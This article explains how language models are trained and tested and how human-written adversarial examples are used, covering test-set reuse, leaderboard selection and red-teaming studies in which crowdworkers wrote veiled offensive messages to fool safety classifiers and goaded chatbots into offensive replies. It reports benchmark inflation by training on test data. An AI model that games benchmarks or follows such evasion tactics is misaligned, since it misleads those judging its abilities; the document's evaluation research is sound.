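# The build, train and test loop for language models, and the place of human-written adversarial data in it

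## How a language model is built, trained, tested and revised

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces either more text or a judgment about the input, such as a label. Its output depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using example texts. Nobody can reliably predict from these numbers how the model will handle a new text, so developers train a model, test it, look at what went wrong, change something and train again. This cycle is the build, train and test loop, and one pass through it, ending with a retrained model, is called a round.

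The loop's speed comes from speech recognition research. According to the textbook *fairness and machine learning* (2021), researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour. TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech whose prototype appeared on CD-ROM in December 1988, already had separate parts for training and testing.

Some texts in the loop come from people trying to make the current model fail. Developers can train the next model on these texts, use them to choose between versions, or save them for a final test. Using a text for one of these purposes often makes it unsuitable for the others.

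### One round, with a message classifier

In a hypothetical example, a team is building a small model whose only task is to label messages on an internet forum as threats or harmless. The team first decides what counts as a threat. "I will find you" is a threat in most places but harmless in a thread about a lost dog. The team also decides how to measure the model's performance. If 2% of messages are threats, a program that labels every message harmless is 98% accurate but catches no threats. So the team builds a dataset that is half threats and half harmless messages, and counts missed threats separately from false alarms.

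Next, the team collects 12,000 messages from the forum's archive, each with a label that three readers agree on. It uses 10,000 for training and divides the other 2,000 into two sets of 1,000.

Few teams train a model from scratch. Most take one already trained on a large amount of general text and continue training it on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. The procedure runs a small batch of messages through the model, compares the outputs with the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats with the next batch. Developers choose the settings that this procedure does not set, called hyperparameters, such as the size of each adjustment, the number of passes through the data and the random numbers used at the start.

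The team then measures the model's accuracy. Suppose the model labels 870 messages correctly in a set of 1,000. The team reads the 130 mistakes. Forty are threats that contain no violent words, and thirty are harmless quotations from films and games. In another twelve, the model was right and the readers had chosen the wrong label. The other 48 have no pattern that the team can identify. For the next round, the team decides to collect more veiled threats, correct the wrong labels and leave the quotations for later.

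After that round, the team looks for regressions, which are messages that the earlier version labelled correctly and the new one gets wrong. If retraining fixes 40 old mistakes and introduces 25 new ones, accuracy rises by 1.5 points, but the team can't see the 25 new mistakes from that figure alone.

A chat model goes through the same loop, though most requests have no single right answer to compare its output with. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that a second model scores highly. Developers train the second model on human preferences, usually people's choices between two answers to the same request.

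### What each set of data is for

The training set holds the examples that a model learns from. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states that "anything goes" on the training set. Developers may duplicate examples, rewrite them or throw half of them away.

Developers use the development set, which many researchers call the validation set, to compare versions of a model. They don't train the model on it, but they use it to pick hyperparameters, decide when to stop training and find errors to read, as the forum team did with its 130 mistakes.

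The team does not use the held-out test set to train the model or to make any choice during development. Potts (2020), in the Stanford lecture *Adversarial testing*, allows evaluation on this set "only after all development is complete". The team then reports the score as an estimate of how the model will do on new messages.

In practice, developers don't always use separate data to choose a model and to report its score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists well-known projects that use one set for both. The developers of RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019, kept the version that scored best on a validation set and reported its score on that same set.

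Training a model on a test item is a serious problem because the item can no longer be used to test that model. Each test item represents many similar messages that nobody has collected. If the model hasn't trained on the item, a correct answer is some evidence that it will handle those messages too. If it has, it may simply be reproducing a stored answer, and there is no way to tell from the score. Any later version that starts from the trained model's parameters has the same problem.

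Models can score almost perfectly on a test by memorising it. When Fregonara and colleagues trained models directly on their test data, accuracy reached exactly 100% on two image tasks and at least 98.9% on three language tasks. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports training T5, a small language model from Google, in the same way. T5 then scored 93.8% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, while the best model on the public leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9%. A reader who saw only those two scores would wrongly conclude that T5 was the more capable model.

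### When a test result guides a choice

A test set can lose its independence even if no one trains on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a test score is a valid estimate as long as the developers settled on the model without regard to the test items. Once they use the score to decide what to try next, the test set has become a development set, and the next model depends on its particular items, including their chance quirks. This happens when developers tune hyperparameters against the test set, stop training when the test score peaks, or use their own judgement to choose the next step after seeing a result.

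The size of the accidents is simple to work out. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will not get exactly 900 of 1,000 messages right. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or about 0.95 points.

Suppose a team trains 20 variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores them all on the same 1,000 test messages. Each score has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be on average about 1.87 standard errors, or 1.8 points, above the true accuracy. The team would then report about 91.8% and a gain of 1.8 points, although the chosen variant is no better than the others. On 1,000 new messages, it should score about 90%.

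The variants' errors are unlikely to be independent, because all 20 face the same messages and most of them tend to get the same hard messages wrong. If the correlation between any two variants' scores is 0.75, the winner's expected bonus halves, to about 0.9 points. A larger test also reduces the bonus. With 10,000 messages and independent errors, the best of 20 should score about 90.6%.

Commercial developers select among many variants of a model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants that Meta tested within one month on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The site's policy let certain companies test in private and publish only their preferred score.

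The harm can be much larger when every result shapes the next attempt than when someone only picks the best of a fixed list. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed this in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, using generated data in which there was nothing to learn. Each data point had 10,000 random attributes and a label set by a coin flip, so no classifier could truly exceed 50% accuracy. They put 10,000 points in a training set and 10,000 in a holdout set. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept only those whose correlation in the holdout set was also large enough and in the same direction. The analyst then combined those attributes into a single classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set and 50% on fresh data.

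A gap of 13 points is about 26 standard errors for a test of that size. Each attribute correlated only weakly, and by chance, with the labels in the holdout set, but the analyst kept the attributes that passed the check and so combined hundreds of these correlations.

As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that limits what the analyst can learn from the holdout set. It compares a result on the training data with the same result on the holdout data. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout items. If they differ, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and counts this against a fixed limit. When the limit is reached, it stops answering. On the coin-flip data, this prevented the false 63%.

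### How much harm reuse does in practice

If reuse did as much harm in ordinary work as in the coin-flip experiment, machine learning's famous test sets would have become worthless years ago. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which are collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. They built new test sets by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could, then ran old and new models on both the original and new sets.

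Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet. Such a drop can be divided into three parts. The adaptivity gap comes from fitting choices to the old test items, and the distribution gap comes from the new images being of a slightly different kind. The third part comes from random sampling, which was far too small to explain drops of this size.

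Recht and colleagues compared earlier and later models to test whether scores fell on new images because of repeated tuning on the old test or because the images themselves differed. Later models had been tuned more on the old test, so if tuning were the cause, their lead should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, it grew, with each point gained on the old test corresponding to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. The models' ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, though they could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

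Part of the ImageNet drop may come from the replication itself. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a bias in how the new images were matched to the old ones. After they corrected for it, about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained, so damage from reuse can account for even less of the drop.

Evidence from language tasks supports the same conclusion. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) wrote new tests for SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and ran over 100 models on them. Scores measured word overlap with the right answer. On new Wikipedia questions, they differed from the original test's scores by 1.5 points on average. When the researchers kept the procedure but changed the source of the passages, model scores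 fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while human scores fell by at most 3.0 points. A difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is given later is called a distribution shift, and here it lowered scores far more than years of competing on one test did. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over one hundred Kaggle competitions and also found little sign of substantial overfitting.

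Fregonara and colleagues recently made the most direct measurement of how much choosing hyperparameters on the test set inflates accuracy. They repeatedly drew 30 random settings, trained a model with each, and compared the setting that scored best on the validation set with the one that scored best on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small test of whether two sentences mean the same. The gain was zero in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, almost always because the same setting scored best on both sets. Rankings did not change, apart from one swap between near-equal neighbours on MRPC and another on CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is grammatical.

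Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers may tune on test data if they disclose it. That is defensible for a blind search through learning rates. But the forum team reads 130 mistakes and writes training data to repair them, so each decision draws on the content of the items as well as on a score. Fregonara and colleagues name manual tuning among the methods that could produce larger gaps. Their figures also cover one search at a time, whereas a popular test set is used in thousands of searches.

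There is also a theoretical reason for caution with language models. The reassuring results are often explained by developers reacting only to a clear new record, so little information leaks from the test set. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that a test with many criteria has many possible records. They attacked four multi-task language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and using the feedback to build a final entry. When the feedback included results by task, that entry undeservedly came first on the reused data in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when the feedback included only new overall records. The attack was deliberate, and they leave open how often normal development causes the same problem.

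*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an open project to turn a general language model into an assistant. Its developers set aside some tests and used others to make decisions during development. Most of their choices also worked on the unseen tests, but in mathematics they found that they had overfit to the MATH test "to some extent". They could detect this only because they had not used the unseen tests to make decisions.

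### Texts that people write to make the model fail

Reusing a test set usually inflates a model's score by a point or two at most, while an unfamiliar kind of text can lower it by ten points or more. To find such texts before their users do, developers can ask people to write some.

A human-written adversarial example is a text that a person writes to make a model fail, and whose correct answer other people can agree on. For example, "I know which bus your daughter takes" is a threat that contains no threatening word, while "I'll murder you if you spoil the ending" is harmless. If the forum classifier gets either one wrong, almost any reader can see the mistake. Other people have to check the writer's claimed answer, a step called label verification, because a writer could otherwise beat any model by insisting on an absurd label.

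Writers do better with a model in the loop, meaning a live model whose answers they see as they write. If a message fails to fool the classifier, they reword it and try again. The fooling rate is the share of submitted examples that the model gets wrong and people get right. If writers submit 200 messages, the model mislabels 60, and the checkers agree with the writer on 45 of those, the fooling rate is 22.5%. A lower rate in the next round may mean that the model is better or that the writers are new or tired.

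Adversarial data can be collected statically, with people writing against a fixed model, or dynamically, with developers retraining the model after each round and the writers attacking the new one. Researchers used the dynamic method with an offensive-language classifier in 2019. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress in dynamic benchmarks can stall after a few rounds.

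Much research on adversarial examples instead studies small changes that a program makes to existing inputs. The program may swap two letters or add a phrase that doesn't affect the meaning. Potts gives an example from the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the program adds "and true is true" to the end. Such changes take almost no work and need no new label, because the right answer stays the same. But they expose only the weaknesses that the programmer thought of. A person can invent a whole situation, though this takes several minutes and a second person has to check the result. That check matters even for tiny edits, because they can change the right answer. In another of Potts's examples, a sentence that followed from the first no longer does once "wine" is replaced with "champagne".

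Red teaming is the search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Employees, outside experts or other models may do the searching, and they often look for harmful behaviour that has no simple label.

### Four places in the loop

If the forum team now has 400 verified messages that fooled its classifier, it can add them to the training data. Training a model on inputs found by attacking it is called adversarial training. The team hopes the model will learn to recognise veiled threats in general. To find out whether it did, the team has to test it on messages that weren't used in training, because the model may score well on these 400 only by having memorised them.

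The 400 messages can instead go into the development set. The team then compares versions by how many of the messages each one gets right, and reads the failures to plan the next round. The messages influence the model through the team's decisions, and the score increasingly overestimates the model's performance with each round.

When the messages serve as a held-out test, developers don't look at them until development is over. Results on such a test can differ greatly from results on an ordinary one. Potts reproduces results from Jia and Liang (2017), who added a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages. The leading system's score dropped from 81.1 to 39.4, and the system that had ranked seventh came first. By contrast, the order of models had barely changed on the replicated photographs of Recht and colleagues, so a ranking that holds on fresh data of the same kind may still change under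 attack.

The last place for adversarial data is in the release condition, a result the model must reach before its developers let anyone use it. For example, the team might decide in advance to release the classifier only if it misses none of 300 new attacks. A model that misses 1% of such attacks still has about a 5% chance of passing, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.05. If the model fails and the team fixes the misses, the next test needs new attacks, because reusing the same 300 would turn them into a development set.

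A team with only 400 messages will want to divide them among these uses, and it should split them by writer or by trick rather than at random, so that versions of the same idea stay together. One writer who finds that the classifier misses threats about school buses may submit 30 versions of the idea. If a random split puts 20 in training and 10 in the test, the test mostly measures whether the model has memorized that idea.

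## An offensive-message classifier attacked in three rounds, 2019

In 2019, researchers at Facebook ran the loop on a classifier much like the forum team's. They paid strangers to attack it and retrained it after each of three rounds. They called the method "build it, break it, fix it", a name they took from a programming contest.

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes that contest. Teams had about two weeks to write software with specific security goals, such as a pair of programs that act as a bank and a cash machine. Rival teams then searched the software for flaws and submitted a test case for each one. For an ordinary bug, the organisers' software accepted the test case only if a reference program passed it and the target failed. Finally, the builders patched their own software. Each patch had to correct a single flaw, but it could resolve many test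 cases. In one 2015 contest, 375 patches resolved 2,252 test cases.

A year later the idea reached language processing. In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) report a contest whose main task was to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The "breakers" took a real sentence and changed it slightly, hoping that a system would get one version right and the other wrong. One team changed "a little too willing" to "just willing enough", which turned a complaint into mild praise and fooled all six systems. Each system broke on 24% to 29% of the pairs. The contest had no phase for fixing the systems and no reference program to settle arguments. The breakers supplied the right answers themselves, and Ettinger and colleagues found some questionable and recommended an outside check in future.

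### How the rounds worked

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) replaced the contest teams with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, and brought back the fixing phase. Fixing now meant retraining the classifier on messages that had fooled it. A programmer who patches a flaw knows which lines changed, but the researchers had to run tests to find out what else the retraining had changed.

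The baseline was BERT, a Google language model, fine-tuned on 114,656 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. About a tenth of the comments were offensive.

The crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The instructions defined an offensive message as one that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a new online acquaintance. Workers could score up to five points, which did not affect their pay. They had two tries at each point and saw the classifier's label after every try. Half of the time they also received a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, to keep the messages varied.

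In round 1 a message had to fool only the baseline, but in rounds 2 and 3 it also had to fool the most recently retrained classifier. Each round ended with 1,000 successful attacks, which the researchers divided into 800 for training, 100 for development and 100 for testing. For every offensive message, they added nine safe ones from conversations between strangers getting to know each other. Two workers had checked each safe message.

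To fix the classifier, they trained it on the Wikipedia comments and the attacks from every round so far. They used the development data to choose the weight of the new messages and the threshold for labeling a message offensive.

They also needed to know whether the attacks taught the classifier anything that ordinary examples would not. So they asked workers for another 3,000 offensive messages, with the same instructions but no classifier to beat, and trained a separate series of classifiers on those.

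### Reading the results

Dinan and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score for offensive messages, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a classifier flags 100 messages, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 80 offensive ones, its precision is 80%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is about 61.5%. Accuracy would be a poor measure here, as it was for the forum team's rare threats. An F1 averaged over both labels in proportion to their frequency would also mislead, since the baseline scored 84.6 on the attacks by that measure without catching any of them.

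The table gives F1 for offensive messages, with a column for each classifier and a row for each test. The classifier in the ordinary-data column was trained on all three batches of messages that workers wrote without trying to fool a classifier.

| Test | Baseline | Ordinary data | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
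| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from round 1 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Attacks from round 2 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Attacks from round 3 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| All attacks | 0.0 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

Across all the attacks, the final classifier scored 67.6 and the one trained on ordinary data scored 41.8. The ordinary-data classifier caught 86 of the 300 attacks in the test. The final classifier caught 195, but still missed more than a third.

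The baseline scored 0 on the attacks in the test because the collection included only messages it had marked safe. The round 1 classifier scored 0 on round 2, and the round 2 classifier scored 0 on round 3, for the same reason. Even an excellent classifier would have scored 0 if workers had needed a million tries to find 1,000 messages that fooled it, so the gain from 0 to 67.6 does not measure improvement.

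A milder form of this problem affects other datasets. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined two datasets that people had written against live models, including Adversarial NLI (see the next section). Both were harder for every model, but there were signs that they lowered the scores of the attacked models most. In a larger experiment, Phang and colleagues used models to filter out easy test items automatically, and the ranking of the tested models depended on which model did the filtering.

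The zeros also exaggerate the steady rise along the bottom row. Between rounds 2 and 3, the combined score rose from 55.5 to 67.6, but the score on the first two rounds' attacks fell slightly. The whole gain came from the round 3 attacks, on which the earlier classifier could only score zero, while the later one had trained on 800 attacks of the same kind.

Comparing the round 1 classifier with the ordinary-data classifier on the round 3 attacks better shows whether training on attacks helps against later ones. Neither classifier had trained on those attacks, and the workers weren't targeting either one. The round 1 classifier caught 22 of the 100 attacks after training on 800 adversarial messages, while the ordinary-data classifier caught 8 after training on 2,400 ordinary messages. Some of the learning therefore carried over, but the round 1 classifier still missed most of the later attacks.

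### How the attacks changed

Workers trying to fool the classifier rarely swore. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary offensive messages, but in only 2.6% of the attacks in round 1 and 1.2% in round 3. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of the ordinary messages, 5.8% of the attacks in round 1 and 9.8% in round 3.

Dinan and colleagues also had people annotate 100 ordinary messages and 100 attacks from round 1 without knowing which were which. They found figurative language in 19% of the attacks and 11% of the ordinary messages. For instance, workers compared people to snakes hiding in the grass, which is insulting even though none of the individual words are. Another 14% of the attacks and 8% of the ordinary messages depended on knowledge of the world, such as the fact that many cultures find eating cats offensive.

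The workers found their task harder each round. Their average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. The share of attempts that got past the classifier fell from 74.3% to 31.1% and then 18.3%.

The fall does not appear to come from tired or less able workers, because they did not get worse at fooling the baseline. The researchers ran every attempt through the baseline as well, and it stayed the same throughout. Their figures imply that it marked about 76% of the attempts as safe in round 2 and about 83% in round 3. The retrained classifiers flagged most of the attempts that the baseline let through.

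But they may have been flagging too much. A classifier that marked every message as offensive would have cut the workers' scores to zero, and the Wikipedia test suggests that retraining moved the classifier partway toward that. Its F1 there fell from 83.3 to 78.0 because precision dropped from 85.3% to 71.4%, although recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. On a test of about 16,000 comments, the final classifier caught about 70 more offensive comments than the baseline and raised about 300 more false alarms.

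This probably happened because every attack was an offensive message that looked harmless, so each correction made the classifier more likely to flag harmless-looking text. The safe messages could do little to counter this, since they were small talk about hobbies and jobs that nobody had written to look offensive.

### Attacks with harmless messages

A harmless message that looks hateful can also make a classifier fail. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) collected such messages, along with hateful ones that look harmless, over four rounds of attacks on a hate-speech classifier. They recruited and trained 20 annotators and gathered 41,255 entries, of which 46% were not hateful.

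From the second round on, half of the entries were edited versions of other entries, changed just enough to reverse the correct label. An annotator might change the target of an attack from black people to the local council, or insert "not" into a claim that Muslims are a threat. A classifier that relies on the name of a group, or on the word "threat", will mislabel one entry in such a pair.

They also checked the labels more thoroughly than Dinan and colleagues, who report that their workers' messages were clearly offensive but do not mention a second person checking each one. In the first round, another annotator checked every entry, and experts reviewed 1,011 disputed ones and threw out 385. In later rounds, three to five people checked each original entry that had fooled the classifier.

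Vidgen and colleagues trained their first classifier on 11 public datasets. In round 1, it misclassified 64.6% of the non-hateful entries and 49.2% of the hateful ones, so a project that collected only hateful entries would have missed the larger weakness. By round 4, the error rates were 23.7% for non-hateful entries and 31.7% for hateful ones. (The paper's text swaps the two labels, but only the labels in its table fit the overall totals.)

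It might also have made that weakness worse. Vidgen and colleagues ran each classifier on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 short test cases. The first round's entries were 65% hateful and included no edited pairs. After training on them, the classifier got 91% of the hateful cases right but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share than before the attacks began. This was the same kind of regression as on Dinan's Wikipedia comments. Two more rounds, which had equal numbers of hateful and harmless entries and included edited pairs, raised the figures to 95% and 93%. Overall accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last.

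That figure probably overstates somewhat how good the classifier is, because the annotators in round 2 worked from a list of known tricks that exploit many of the same weaknesses HateCheck tests. Vidgen and colleagues point out the overlap, and add that passing HateCheck shows only that a classifier lacks certain faults.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, provides the resulting detector. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counted 65,880 downloads of it in one month. Among eight detectors tested on text written by language models, it came third, with an F1 of 0.825. This result shows that a classifier from such a loop can work reasonably well on text that wasn't written to fool it. It doesn't show how much the adversarial data contributed, because nobody built the same detector without that data.

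### What three rounds leave open

Nobody attacked Dinan's final classifier with new single messages. Its score of 67.6 comes from attacks written against earlier versions, and it had trained on other messages from the same three rounds. The round 2 classifier also did well on the attacks it had trained on, but workers could still fool it. A fourth round of the same task would have shown whether the workers' success rate kept falling from 18.3%.

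Vidgen and colleagues ran a fourth round, in which the overall error rate barely changed. It had fallen from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3% in the second and 27.8% in the third, and was 27.7% in the fourth. Retraining may have stopped helping, or the annotators may have been improving as fast as the classifier. Vidgen and colleagues favour the second explanation, and all three retrained classifiers did worse on the later rounds' test sets than on the first round's. Even the early fall is hard to interpret, because from round 2 the annotators made their edits without seeing the classifier's answers.

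Dinan's test is also small. With 100 attacks per round, a recall of 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the slight drops on older attacks between rounds 2 and 3 could easily be chance. Dinan and colleagues don't mention keeping any worker's messages out of the training set. When Vidgen and colleagues held out some annotators' entries, performance "dropped substantially", and from then on about half of each test set came from annotators with no entries in the training set. Part of the 67.6 may come from the classifier having learned particular workers' habits.

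The comparison with ordinary data has a similar bias, because each classifier did better than the other on the kind of message it had trained on. The ordinary-data classifier scored 88.0 on ordinary messages, compared with 83.7 for the final adversarially trained one. On attacks, the adversarially trained classifier scored 67.6, compared with 41.8 for the ordinary-data one. Which data is better overall depends on what people will send, and a later section covers controlled experiments on that question.

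After three rounds of single messages, Dinan and colleagues showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive reply. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself, but not as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" The workers' average score went back up from 1.6 to 2.89. (The paper also states that 76.8% of these replies got past the classifier, which is inconsistent with that score. Each point a worker missed meant two failed tries, so the share could be at most about 41%.) After retraining on these replies, a classifier given the conversation scored 66.4, and one given only the reply scored 59.0.

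A year later, another Facebook team found the same problem in much better classifiers. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) started from a model already trained on a large amount of Reddit conversation and trained classifiers on the Wikipedia comments, the ordinary messages and the adversarial ones. The larger classifier scored 84.8 on the Wikipedia test and 85.9 on Dinan's attacks, so a classifier can do well on both. Xu and colleagues then had crowdworkers chat with bots and goad them into saying something offensive. The same classifier scored 60.7 on messages from those chats, and 80.8 after such chats were added to its training data.

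## Adversarial NLI: a new test set after every round

Dinan and colleagues held back only 100 attacks per round for testing, too few for other researchers to use to compare models. Later in 2019, two of them joined a larger team that ran the same kind of loop on a different task, with test sets as its main product. Their paper, *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), describes three rounds of attacks, each with its own test set of at least 1,000 examples.

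The task is natural language inference (NLI), deciding whether a statement follows from a text. Meta AI (2020) announced the dataset with an example. The text "Socrates is a man, and men are mortal" entails "Socrates is mortal", contradicts "Socrates is immortal", and is neutral towards "Socrates is a philosopher", which may or may not be true.

By 2019, models scored highly on the two standard NLI datasets, with RoBERTa reaching about 93% on SNLI and 91% on MNLI. Crowdworkers had written the statements in both datasets without trying to fool a model. Nie and colleagues suspected that such models relied on accidental patterns in the data, and that people without special training could expose this.

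### One round in four steps

A crowdworker receives a passage and a target label, and writes a statement that fits the label but that the model will misclassify. In round 3, one passage reported that a motorcyclist was in hospital after hitting a lamppost. The target label was entailment, and the worker wrote that the lamppost was stationary.

The worker then sees the model's prediction, with the probability of each label. If the model predicts the target label, the worker tries again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. In the lamppost example, the model predicted "neutral", so the worker succeeded and then explained the likely cause of the mistake.

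In the third step, two other people check the writer's label. If both agree with it, the example counts as a verified failure. If they disagree with each other, a third person decides. If both choose the same label but it differs from the writer's, they can overrule the writer, and the example goes into the training set with their label. The researchers discard examples when no agreement is reached.

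Finally, the researchers retrain the model on the new examples together with the older data, and the next round's writers attack the result.

The development and test sets contain only verified failures, in nearly equal numbers for each label. The training set also includes unchecked statements that the model judged correctly. Verified failures made up only 9.5% of all the examples, so most of the adversarial training data never fooled a model. When Nie and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of each kind, the verified failures were much more useful than the unchecked examples, especially in later rounds.

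The target in round 1 was BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. For rounds 2 and 3 the researchers switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model, and trained several copies that differed only in their random seed. The software picked one copy at random for each attempt so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The passages came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds. Round 3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles.

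| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model attacked | BERT | RoBERTa copies | RoBERTa copies |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Verified failures (fooling rate) | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average seconds per verified failure | 199 | 355 | 284 |

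The fooling rate more than halved between rounds 1 and 2, but retraining was only one of the changes. Round 2 also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a better model. Without any adversarial training data, RoBERTa got about half of the round 1 test right, and that test consisted entirely of examples BERT had got wrong. The limit on tries also doubled, which allowed the average number of tries to rise.

Comparing rounds 2 and 3 is fairer if it covers only Wikipedia passages, because the type of model, the source of the passages and the limit on tries are then the same. The round 3 models had trained on 45,460 more examples, and the fooling rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9%. That is a small drop for so much extra data, though the writers may have improved too.

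### Scores after three rounds

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each test. Guessing would score about 33% on the adversarial tests. "Ordinary data" here means SNLI and MNLI. The final RoBERTa model also trained on FEVER, a collection of factual claims paired with evidence.

| Model and training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
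| RoBERTa, all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| BERT, ordinary data | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| BERT, plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 86.3 |
| BERT, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 |
| BERT, plus rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 85.6 |

RoBERTa's final scores of 73.8, 48.9 and 44.4 are far above its starting scores, and its MNLI score did not fall. Dinan's classifier, by contrast, lost precision on ordinary comments after training on attacks that were all offensive. Nie's writers produced examples of all three labels, so their attacks did not push the model towards any one answer, which probably helped preserve its MNLI score.

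BERT's scores are better evidence of whether training on old attacks helps with new ones, because nobody attacked BERT after round 1. Training on the first two rounds raised its score on the round 3 test from 28.8 to 33.4, which is no better than guessing. Adding round 3's own training examples raised it to 46.1. As with the offensive-message classifier, most of the improvement on a round's attacks came from training on other attacks from the same round.

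Results on tests from outside the project were more mixed. Nie and colleagues used a set of stress tests, each isolating one known weakness, and tuned their models on separate examples of each kind before testing them. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's score on numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6. The writers had also often used numbers to fool the models. Numbers appeared in 38% of the round 1 failures that a linguist examined and 32% of those from round 2. Scores on antonyms rose by about 4 to 5 points, while those on negation and on misleading word overlap hardly changed.

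Some writers' examples appeared only in the test sets, to check whether a model had merely learned the habits of the writers in its training data. RoBERTa with ordinary training data scored 31.4 on these writers' examples and 31.1 on the whole test. After training on all three rounds, it scored 49.7 and 53.7. BERT and XLNet, a third model, show similar gaps of 5.1 and 3.1 points after the same training. A few points of the improvement therefore probably come from familiarity with particular writers, though Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible.

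For the other check, Nie and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa that was given only the statements, without the passages. With all the training data, it scored 46.3 on round 2 and 42.8 on round 3, about two points below the version given both. They conclude that the tests are extremely hard. The result also leaves it unclear how much of RoBERTa's progress on those two rounds came from better reading comprehension. Without the passage, a model can beat guessing only by using patterns in the statements, such as a negation that signals a contradiction. The statement-only version had scored close to chance with ordinary training data, so it must have learned these patterns from the adversarial examples.

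### What a test made of failures can measure

Every item in the round 3 test had fooled an earlier version of RoBERTa, so a score of 44.4 doesn't mean that RoBERTa misclassifies more than half of all statements. The earlier version scored 20.4 on the test, although only 8.6% of what people wrote had verifiably fooled it. The 8.6% doesn't measure the failure rate in use either, because most users aren't trying to cause mistakes, and those who are may have better methods.

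In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object that such a test can also fail to identify the better of two models. A new model can do well on it by making fewer mistakes than the attacked model, or just by making different ones. Suppose two models each get 90% of ordinary examples right, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test built from the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second scores 90%. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a researcher could exploit this by not training the new model on the text the attacked model was originally trained on.

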